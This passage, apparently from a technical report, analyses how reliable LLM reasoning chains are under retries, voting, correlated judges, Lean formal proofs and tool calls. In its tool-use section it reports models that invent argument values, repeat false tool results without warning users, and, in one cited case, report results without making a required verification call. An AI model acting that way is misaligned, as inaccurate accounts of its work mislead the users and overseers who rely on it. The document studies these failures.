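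*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* extends the analysis of retries to a whole chain of N steps. At each step the model generates a candidate from the results kept so far. The system keeps the first candidate that passes, and it abandons the whole run if the check rejects M candidates in a row. Suppose that, whenever everything kept so far is correct, the check rejects an attempt with probability at most u, and an accepted result is wrong with probability at most α. The chance of running out of attempts at a step is then at most u^M, and

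R ≥ [(1 − u^M)(1 − α)]^N

Here R counts an abandoned run as a failure. The steps do not have to be independent, because u and α limit probabilities conditional on any correct history, and the chain rule multiplies these conditional probabilities.

Raising M makes the first factor approach 1 but leaves the second unchanged. To guarantee that the run fails with probability at most δ, using a finite number of attempts, the error rate among accepted results must satisfy

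α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

For 100 steps and a 5% failure target, the threshold is about 0.0005, or one wrong result per 2,000 accepted. This is close to δ/N, so in a chain ten times as long, wrong results must be about ten times rarer among those accepted. With an α of 0.023, the check in the first illustration guarantees a reliability of only 0.10 over 100 steps. To meet the threshold, its false acceptance rate would have to fall from 0.20 to about 0.004 if the model's own reliability stayed at 0.90. Proof checkers may achieve that for formal statements, but the judges that Iyengar studied accepted half of all wrong answers.

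In the paper's example, which uses invented numbers, a chain has 100 steps and allows 12 attempts at each. The check rejects half of all attempts, and at most 0.0002 of accepted results are wrong. The bound on R is then just above 0.956. Running out of attempts adds about 2.4 percentage points to the possible failure rate, and wrong acceptances add about 2. Only wrong acceptances matter to someone reading a finished chain, because an abandoned run produces no conclusion. The system may need up to 1,200 attempts but on average makes fewer than 200, since half of all attempts pass.

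A stricter check can lower α, but it usually rejects more correct work too. The expected number of attempts is roughly proportional to the number of steps divided by the chance that an attempt passes. Requiring several checkers to all agree can therefore take a lot of computation in long chains, because longer chains need more checkers and each one rejects some correct steps.

The guarantee assumes that, given the results so far, all attempts at a step are independent and have the same chances. Rejected attempts must not influence later ones, which excludes systems that show the model why its last attempt failed. Everything passed forward has to be correct, so checking only the answer is not enough if the system also passes on the reasoning behind it. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the limits hold after every correct history, because the average α can be good even if the check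 nearly always fails at one step.

The paper states that its experiments do not directly test these guarantees. Some use pairs of unrelated mathematics problems, and others use complete arithmetic answers. In the paired problems, the system carries several candidates forward and continues even when none meets the selection rule. The arithmetic results show that repeated attempts can help much more on some problems than on others. One small model's success rate on three-digit base-7 addition rose from 8% to 98% within 32 attempts, but it solved no base-7 multiplication problem with seven or more digits in the same number of attempts.

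### Voting through a million steps

Voting can raise the reliability of an accepted step, but retrying cannot. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

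MAKER assigns each move to a separate call to a language model, in this case GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The call receives the overall strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new positions, which the system passes to the next call. For every move, the system collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of all the others. If each answer is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, then

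P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Requiring a lead of k votes raises the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), to the power k. With p at 0.999, single answers would produce about a thousand errors in a million moves. A lead of two cuts the error rate to one in a million, which gives only a 35% chance of a perfect run. A lead of three cuts it to one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

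With a required lead of three votes, MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. The system also discarded replies that were very long or wrongly formatted, because preliminary tests had linked both faults to confused reasoning. This filter helped mainly with errors that cluster on particular moves. When the system allowed long replies and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Even with the filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

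The result may not apply to more open-ended steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Each move had one right answer, so the system could count votes by exact comparison and the researchers could measure p before the full run. But two good plans for an experiment may have hardly a sentence in common. Meyerson and colleagues expect that steps requiring ideas will involve some uncertainty that may be impossible to remove.

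Voting also makes a step less reliable when the most common answer is wrong. If p is 0.4, a lead of three lowers the chance of the right answer to 0.23. Suppose most samples of the irrigation model leave out the possibility that the farmer chose which plots got the new schedule. A vote would then favour the flawed interpretation, and the large majority would make it look well supported.

### Checks with the same blind spots

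Suppose the step that reached 0.977 passes a second check with the same error rates. If the two checks err independently, the second pass multiplies the odds by 4.75 again and raises the reliability to 0.995. But the first check has already accepted every wrong step that reaches the second. If the second check accepts 70% of those wrong steps and 95% of the correct ones, passing it multiplies the odds by only 1.36 and raises the reliability to 0.983. If it accepts every step that the first check accepted, the second pass adds nothing.

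Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes the majority output. Engineers estimated the system's reliability by assuming that the programs would fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran each version on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

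Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those tests. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds numbers. Programs from different universities also shared faults.

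Redundancy still helped, because a second program caught most failures of the first. By the published counts, an average program failed on about 702 tests and an average pair failed together on about 13, although independence would have predicted less than one joint failure per pair. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than the theory says, and warned that their result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied to them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can establish independence for extremely reliable software.

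### Correlated errors between language models

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same option 60% of the time, while choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even after allowing for a shared developer or architecture.

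In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper puts the typical correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

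Those studies compare models that answer questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models as judges, which is closer to checking. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two responses, and each agreed with the reference verdict 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and joint errors were 7.7 times as common as independence would predict. These figures imply that when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. Agreement from a second judge therefore multiplies the odds that the verdict is correct by about 1.6, compared with 11.5 if their errors were independent.

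A common summary of such results is the effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)c), where n is the actual number and c is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the truth, so some shared errors may be on questions where people disagree. But the effective number was also about 2 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

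A panel equivalent to more independent judges is not always more accurate. By this formula, Hossain and colleagues' main panel of ten judges, built from five small open models, was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. On a smaller set of examples, a panel of five open-model judges and six frontier models was equivalent to 3.8, while a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was equivalent to 1.4. The majority vote of those three was still right more often, 93.3% of the time against 91.5% for the larger panel, because each was much more accurate than the small models.

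Whether extra judges help also depends on the subject. Iyengar shows that a majority vote of several judge calls makes a pass weaker evidence whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. On the competition mathematics problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so a pass multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 1.79 instead of 1.84. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a vote cannot catch those. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%, so the extra calls were worthwhile.

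A model checking its own work is an extreme case of shared blind spots. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. Checking improved results most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own solutions. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Self-checking may help stronger models less partly because they already check their work while solving, which leaves less for a separate check to find. Qwen3 models checked their work this way in 96% of their solutions. Checking also helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where confirming an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

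An additional check can still be useful when the effective number is low. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that the effective number is an average over all cases, so it may not reflect the value of a check that uses different evidence and helps in a small, identifiable group of them. In the irrigation example, another model rereading the interpretation might well overlook the farmer's choice of plots, as the first did, but the trial's record of how the plots were assigned would reveal it.

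## Formally checked steps and the doubt that remains

Proof assistants accept wrong steps less often than any other check. They test each inference against fixed rules, so they don't miss errors for the same reasons a model does when it rereads its own argument. But they can only test formal statements, and most chains are written in ordinary language. Most of the doubt about a formally checked step is therefore about whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original claim.

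### What the kernel tests

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A person or a model writes a statement in Lean's language and then a proof, usually as a list of short commands. Lean's outer software expands the commands into a proof that spells out every inference, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the expanded proof. In Lean, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Wherever a proof uses such a function, the kernel checks that the input is a proof of P and rejects the whole proof if it isn't.

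With this design, mistakes in the expansion should do no harm, because the kernel checks the output. A proof's length also matters little, because the kernel applies the same rules to every line. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines, more than any referee could read.

Four things can still be wrong after the kernel accepts a proof. The proof may rest on an extra axiom or an unfinished placeholder. The kernel or the software around it may have a bug. The formal statement may not mean the same thing as the prose statement. And the chain may apply a true lemma where the lemma's hypotheses do not hold.

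### Axioms and placeholders

Lean lets an author write "sorry" as a placeholder for a proof, and later results can then depend on the unproved claim. An author can also declare a new axiom, which assumes a claim without proof. Both are easy to find with a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, uses three standard axioms, so any other name on the list needs an explanation. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an inspection of this kind that found no placeholders or added axioms in ten main files.

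A theorem's axiom list can also change for harmless reasons. When the website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* rechecked its 26 Lean files with a newer release of Lean, the lists for eight theorems included a standard axiom that their pages did not mention. In the example the site examined, Lean had found a different proof of a minor fact, and the theorem's meaning had not changed.

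### Faults in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders and the kernel accepted it, but it was wrong. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the kernel failed to check certain parameters of nested data types, and an invalid expression hidden there could make it accept a proof of anything. A separately written checker called nanoda should have caught this, but the week-old version that tested the proof had an unrelated bug and accepted it too.

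Days later, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had let through. Such cases emerged almost immediately. An OpenAI researcher used a cybersecurity model to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reported on 1 August that nanoda caught every mistake the model found. A second kernel therefore reduces the doubt, provided both are up to date.

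An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger these soundness bugs by accident, because triggering them requires code that sends specially built declarations straight to the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that very few soundness bugs were found in many years of Lean, until a short spike in 2026 as AI models became good at finding them. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to.

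Faults outside the kernel can mislead a reader too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, nonsensical proof displayed with the check marks that normally signal success. The kernel's logic was sound, but a low-level function that cuts up strings was faulty.

Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner also produced a version in Rust. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

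The known cases of false acceptance come mostly from searches for bugs, so they don't give a rate for ordinary use. If several current kernels accept a proof, the chance that it is invalid is probably less than one in a thousand.

### When the formal statement says something else

Formalization errors are much more common. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement compiles, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will compile.

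Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made the opposite kind of mistake when stating Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Six kernels accepted a proof of the misstated version, which uses such a subtraction instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the target. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this version for every even target from 6 upwards.

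A mistake that makes a formal statement stronger than the prose claim usually makes it false, which blocks the proof. The errors left among accepted statements therefore tend to be those that make the formal statement weaker than the prose claim, and so easier to prove. Adding more kernels cannot reveal these errors, because every kernel checks the same formal statement.

For some theorems, the best available evidence that a formal statement expresses the intended theorem is that it has been proved. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions it needs run to about 5,600 lines, and Xena Project reports no one who claims to have checked all the unusual groups among them. If one of those definitions were wrong, the list would probably be missing a real group and the theorem would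 be false, so a successful proof is good evidence that the statement is right. A proof would be much weaker evidence for a theorem that an extra hypothesis could make trivial.

The available rates measure different things:

| What someone compared | Share with a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Main theorem of a paper and its Lean code, for 290 OpenAI theorems | about 13% |
| Reasoning step and its Lean statement, for 30,809 steps | 18.6% |

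The first figure comes from Xena Project, which found that for about 38 of the theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did. For instance, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture claims the full conjecture, while the code proves one of its corollaries. So 13% is how often a reader would be mistaken in taking the presence of Lean code as proof of the main result, not how often a translator gets a statement wrong. The second figure is from the *Safe* study described below, in which a small language model judged whether the meanings matched. Similarly, all 26 of Artificial Wasteland's files passed six kernels, but 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved.

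A correct formal proof may provide little evidence that the accompanying prose proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish finding any Lean proof of a theorem from faithfully translating its written proof. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its prose proof. The Lean proof still establishes its own statement, but if a chain reuses an intermediate claim from the prose, that claim is still unverified model output unless the Lean code contains it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a perfect translator but does not establish how often a good one fails.

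Using a lemma when its hypotheses don't hold produces a similar gap. In Lean, a proof that uses a lemma must also prove the lemma's hypotheses, but nothing enforces this when the argument returns to prose. For instance, the irrigation lemma does not apply if the farmer chose the plots, but a model can use it anyway. How often this happens depends on who writes the surrounding prose, so the rate can't be inferred from any property of Lean.

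### What people checked in the Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five physicists and mathematicians a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. The committee kept the proof private while reviewing it. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that their main task was to compare the Lean definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also checking whether the formal version matched the informal one.

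By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found a problem that a kernel cannot detect. OpenAI had proposed a formal theorem for judging its claim, but proving it would not quite have shown that the result was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, and proof checkers do not check attribution either. They concluded that, because a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, the hard question for such a problem is whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

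### Checking prose one step at a time

A chain of ordinary reasoning may need dozens of translations instead of one. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, built a system that takes a finished solution to a mathematics problem through four stages:

1. A language model splits the solution into steps. If its output is unusable, the system cuts the text at full stops and line breaks, which can split a decimal number in two.
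2. GPT-4o writes a Lean statement for each step, with what the step starts from as hypotheses and what it claims as the goal. It gets up to three attempts, and it may decide that a step is too simple to need a check.
3. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model that writes Lean proofs, makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement. Lean tests each attempt.
4. The system records whether the step needed no check, had no usable translation, was proved or was not proved. A small neural network turns the sequence of these outcomes into a score for the whole solution. The system then combines this score with a process reward model's estimate of future success.

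A shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and a model concludes that it originally cost $36. The Lean hypotheses are that the sale price is 14.40 and that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price. The proof that the original price is 36 succeeds, but the second hypothesis already interprets "60% off". If the model had misread this as 60% of the original price, it would have concluded that the shirt originally cost $24, and a translation with the same misreading would also have passed.

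Liu and colleagues ran the system on 43,652 steps that Llama 3.1, a small 2024 model, wrote while solving competition problems. It produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 of them, or 71%, and proved 25,017 of those statements. The judge found 5,733 of the statements a poor match for their steps. Poor matches could therefore make up anywhere from zero of the proved statements, if none of them were proved, to 23%, if all of them were. The argument about statements that are too weak suggests that some were proved.

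The outcomes contain some useful information, but not much. On a set of 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 answered 49.1% correctly with one attempt. Choosing among five attempts raised this to 58.1% with the better of two process reward models, 55.1% with the Lean outcomes alone, and 60.0% with that reward model and the Lean outcomes combined. At least one of the five attempts was right on 70.8% of the problems. When GPT-4o wrote the solutions, adding the Lean outcomes to the reward model improved accuracy by only 0.6 points.

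### A failed proof is not a refutation

Of the steps that Safe proved, 56.7% belonged to solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps it tried and failed to prove. The odds of a correct final answer were therefore about 1.9 times as high for proved steps as for those it failed to prove. The 40.4% figure would be surprisingly high if a failed proof meant that the step was wrong.

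A proof attempt can fail because the step is wrong, because a correct step was translated into a false formal statement, or because the prover stopped too early. To refute a formal statement, a system has to prove its negation. For example, Lean can disprove the statement "for every x, if x² = 9 then x = 3" because −3 is a counterexample. That refutes the inference from x² = 9 to x = 3 but not the conclusion, since x may still be 3. A refutation, like a proof, applies only to the formal statement. If a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem omits the requirement that the numbers be positive, setting them all to zero refutes that version but not the theorem.

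Systems based on automatic logic solvers can separate these outcomes more easily. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step into premises and a conclusion, then uses a solver to check whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the step is valid and scores 1. If the premises imply the opposite of the conclusion, the step scores 0. An undecided step gets partial credit, because it may be correct but too hard for the solver. A step whose translation never becomes valid code also scores 0, although a failed translation doesn't show whether the step is true.

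LogicTrack combines this score with a check that the premises come from the problem or from acceptable common knowledge and do not contradict one another. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so without that last requirement an unsound step could pass. If the combined score is too low, the model rewrites the step before continuing. VeriCoT, an earlier system, checks the steps only after the answer is complete. Hu and colleagues argue that by then an early mistake may have spread to later steps. VeriCoT's verified solutions can serve as training data.

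Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, LogicTrack did better in 133 of 168 comparisons across seven models and eight sets of problems. More verified steps did not always mean more correct answers, however:

| Model and problem set | Unverified steps, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 37% → 24% | 54% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ProntoQA | 35% → 16% | 92% → 97% |
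| Gemini-2.5, FOLIO | 76% → 28% | 79% → 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LogiQA | 46% → 16% | 62% → 55% |

When GPT-4o-mini rewrote its reasoning on LogiQA, the solver accepted it much more often, but the model got more answers wrong. Gemini-2.5's results on ProntoQA are a good reason not to treat unverified steps as errors. Before any rewriting, it answered 99% of the questions correctly, although the solver could not verify 64% of its steps.

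The formal language can also define falsehood differently from the original problem. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* reports a Lean translation test in which agreement was 99.0% on true items but only 36.6% on false ones, because the problems and Lean used different logics. Such a mismatch arises, for example, when puzzles treat a claim as false unless their rules establish it, whereas Lean requires a proof of the negation. If the rules never mention whether Anna owns a dog, the puzzle's answer is "false", but Lean can prove neither that she does nor that she doesn't. An audit that used only true items would have almost entirely missed the mismatch.

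A step that a prover fails to prove should therefore keep its model-generated label, with its reliability lowered somewhat depending on the prover. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 is far weaker than the systems of late 2026, and a strong prover's failure on a simple statement is a better reason to suspect the step or its translation than a weak prover's failure.

### Giving an accepted step a number

An accepted step can be wrong because the checker had a fault, or because the translation was unfaithful and the prose claim is also wrong. Let κ be the probability of a checker fault, e the share of accepted statements that don't match their prose, and w the share of those mismatches in which the prose step is correct anyway. The sum of doubts then gives a lower bound:

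step reliability ≥ 1 − κ − e(1 − w)

The share of mistranslations, e, has to be estimated from accepted statements, because proof attempts filter out some mistranslations and not others. In a hypothetical audit, experts compare 200 accepted statements with their prose and find six mismatches, so e is 0.03. The prose claim is correct anyway in three of the six, so w is 0.5 and e(1 − w) is 0.015. With κ at 0.001, the step's reliability is 0.984.

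Even if the experts find no mismatches, the figure should still be below 1. With no errors in 200 independent cases, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, and a cautious estimate would use about that rate. For Safe's proved statements, the totals alone would guarantee a figure of only about 0.77, even if the judge's verdicts were all correct.

This number applies to the lemma as stated in prose, conditional on any hypotheses it states. If the chain has no separate entry for those hypotheses, the step that uses the lemma must have a lower reliability to account for doubt about whether they hold.

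Multiplying these numbers across a chain assumes that the errors are independent, which the audit can't show. Twenty steps at 0.985 have a product of 0.74, but without independence R could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.985. When one model translates all the steps, the errors are likely to occur together. If its translations don't account for Lean's natural numbers including zero, the same error will probably appear wherever that matters, and if it gets a shared definition wrong, every statement that uses the definition inherits the mistake. When errors are positively dependent in this way, the product may be too low for the chain as a whole.

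The same dependence makes a second translation less useful. Suppose that 3% of translations are wrong and a system keeps only those that match a second attempt. If correct translations always match, and the same model repeats its mistake 60% of the time, 1.8% of the kept translations are still wrong. If a different translator makes the second attempt and repeats the mistake only 5% of the time, about 0.15% are wrong. Audits also become less informative, because checking 200 statements that share a dozen definitions mostly tests those definitions. A better test is for someone else to write the formal statement from the original claim without seeing the first translation, then try to prove that the two are equivalent.

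## Tool-computed steps and the propagation of numerical uncertainty

The irrigation program's answer of 0.4 tonnes per hectare is uncertain for two reasons. The program may have computed the wrong thing, for example because the model fetched last year's yields, and even a correct computation may rely on yields that only approximate the true ones. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard method for the second problem, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The method does not cover the first problem. JCGM (2008) warns that blunders in recording or analysing data can cause large errors, and that uncertainty figures are not meant to account for them. A result such as 0.4 ± 0.2 therefore holds only if there was no blunder, and the chance of a blunder needs a separate estimate.

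### Whether the tool computed the right thing

A blunder can occur in the model's request, in the tool or its data, or in the model's reading of the result. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | In the irrigation chain | Does the tool report a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing argument | The request leaves out the trial's number | Yes |
| Wrong argument | The request names the wrong year | No |
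| Stale source | The agency has not uploaded the final harvest | No |
| Software fault | The program skips yields written with a decimal comma | No |
| Misread units | The model takes bushels per acre for tonnes per hectare | No |

Errors that trigger a message mostly cause delays, because the model can correct the request. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) counted the calls its server rejected. On the hardest tasks, MiniMax-M2 left out a required argument 13.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.3 times for Claude Opus 4.6. These errors can still be a warning sign, since most models in *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) succeeded on fewer tasks when they made more tool-call errors.

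Silent errors matter more for step reliability. According to *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), the main difficulty in tool use has shifted from syntax to meaning and logic, so a well-formed call is weak evidence of a correct one. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), the specialized model watt-tool-70B got 91.2% of its calls fully right, and most models in the study regularly supplied wrong values. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes one cause: when a user leaves out something the tool needs, models tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking. If nobody told the irrigation model which year to use, it might fill one in and get a valid table for the wrong year's harvest.

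To estimate how often tool calls do what the task required, evaluators have to check a sample of calls against the task. The share of calls that run without an error message will overestimate this rate. It also helps to count errors by origin, as *CRITICTOOL* (2025) does when it separates a model's mistakes from failures of the environment, such as timeouts. A new model changes the rate of model mistakes but probably not the rate of environment failures.

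### Following wrong results and ignoring right ones

A correct tool call can still return a wrong value, and models often repeat it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool, a code executor and a sub-agent (a second model that summarizes documents), then altered what the tools returned. In the main test, the false values were plausible. For example, a search result might name a former German chancellor as the current one.

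| Tool | False results repeated in the answer | Same, where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, still repeated about half of the false search results. The 14 models repeated false results much less often when the results were implausible, with a rate of 12.6% for unrelated values such as "11" as the name of the chancellor.

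When two Qwen models repeated a false number from the code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. But across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false search or code result warned the user. A record of the chain should therefore keep the reasoning as well as the answer, because doubts about a tool's result may appear only in the reasoning. In a test with six models, prompting them to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered the share of false results they repeated from 40% to 30% for the code executor and from 75% to 70% for search.

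*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested the opposite failure, in which a model calls a tool and then ignores the value it returns. In 750 tasks, the tool returned the value that counted as correct, which contradicted what a model would probably remember, such as an old share price. The 19 models ignored the tool's value in 0.7% to 30.4% of these tasks, with a median of 2.8%. By a stricter automatic count, the median rate was highest in finance, at 12%, and below 1% in cybersecurity.

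Failing to call the tool at all was more common. Even Grok-4.3, which did this least often, skipped the call in 11.8% of the tasks. The answer may not show that the call was skipped. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash reported results without calling any tool, although its instructions required a verification call first. In another case, the model's answer included the claim that nobody had posted a certain payment schedule, but the tool it had used returned no information about schedules. Both claims are model-generated, regardless of their wording, so the provenance label should come from the system's log of calls.

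The rates for following and ignoring results are conditional, and have to be weighted by how often the tool is right. Let t be the probability that the tool returns a correct value, a the share of wrong values that the model repeats, and i the share of correct values that it ignores. The doubt about the resulting claim is then roughly

(1 − t)a + ti

Suppose t is 0.98, a is 0.68 and i is 0.03. Repeating wrong values adds 0.014 to the doubt, while ignoring correct ones adds 0.029 because correct values are much more common. In ordinary use i is probably lower, since all of Soni's returned values contradicted what the models were likely to expect. If i were 0.005, repeating wrong values would add more doubt than ignoring correct ones. The formula also slightly overstates confidence, because a model that rejects a wrong value may replace it with another wrong one.

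If a later step uses a tool's result, both steps can fail in this way. Yang and colleagues had six models look up a fact and then calculate with it. Accuracy was above 98% when both tools returned correct values, but fell to between 20% and 26% when both returned false ones.

### Standard uncertainty

If there was no blunder, we still need to know how close 0.4 is to the true gain. The GUM's method works for computed results as well as laboratory readings. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), an introduction to the current set of guides, explicitly covers computational processes.

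The method starts with a measurement model, a function that gives the quantity of interest from its inputs:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

For a tool-computed step, the program can serve as f. In the irrigation case, f is the difference between the two average yields.

Each input has a standard uncertainty, a standard deviation describing how far the true value could reasonably be from the estimate. A Type A evaluation calculates it from the statistics of repeated observations. In an example from JCGM, 20 temperature readings have a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, and dividing by √20 gives a standard uncertainty of 0.33 °C for their average.

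A Type B evaluation uses information other than the statistics of repeated readings, such as a calibration certificate, a handbook or expert judgment. If a certificate gives an uncertainty of 240 micrograms at three standard deviations, the standard uncertainty is 80 micrograms. If a handbook gives only a maximum error L, and all errors within ±L seem equally likely, the standard uncertainty is L/√3. A Type B figure can be as reliable as a Type A one, because a standard uncertainty calculated from only ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%.

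### The law of propagation

The GUM combines these figures with the law of propagation of uncertainty:

u² = (c₁u₁)² + (c₂u₂)² + … + (c_N u_N)² + 2 × (sum over pairs i < j of cᵢcⱼuᵢuⱼrᵢⱼ)

Here u is the combined standard uncertainty of the result, and uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of input i. The sensitivity coefficient cᵢ is the partial derivative of f with respect to input i, or how much the result changes per unit change in that input, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of inputs i and j. The last term in the formula is the covariance term, which is zero if the inputs are uncorrelated.

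JCGM gives a numerical alternative to differentiating a program by hand, which is to run the calculation once with one input raised by its standard uncertainty and once with it lowered by the same amount. Half the difference between the two results is cᵢuᵢ.

Suppose the irrigation averages are 5.4 and 5.0 tonnes per hectare, each from 20 plots, and that yields under each schedule have a standard deviation of 0.45. Each average then has a standard uncertainty of 0.45/√20, or 0.10. The sensitivity coefficients are 1 and −1, because raising the first average raises the gain and raising the second lowers it. Without correlation,

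u² = 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02

so u is 0.14. But suppose the plots come in 20 neighbouring pairs, with one plot of each pair on each schedule. Neighbours share soil, so their yields tend to be high or low together. With a correlation of 0.5,

u² = 0.10² + 0.10² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

and u is only 0.10. The correlation helps here because shared errors partly cancel in a difference. In a sum they reinforce each other, and the same correlation would raise the uncertainty of the two averages' total from 0.14 to 0.17.

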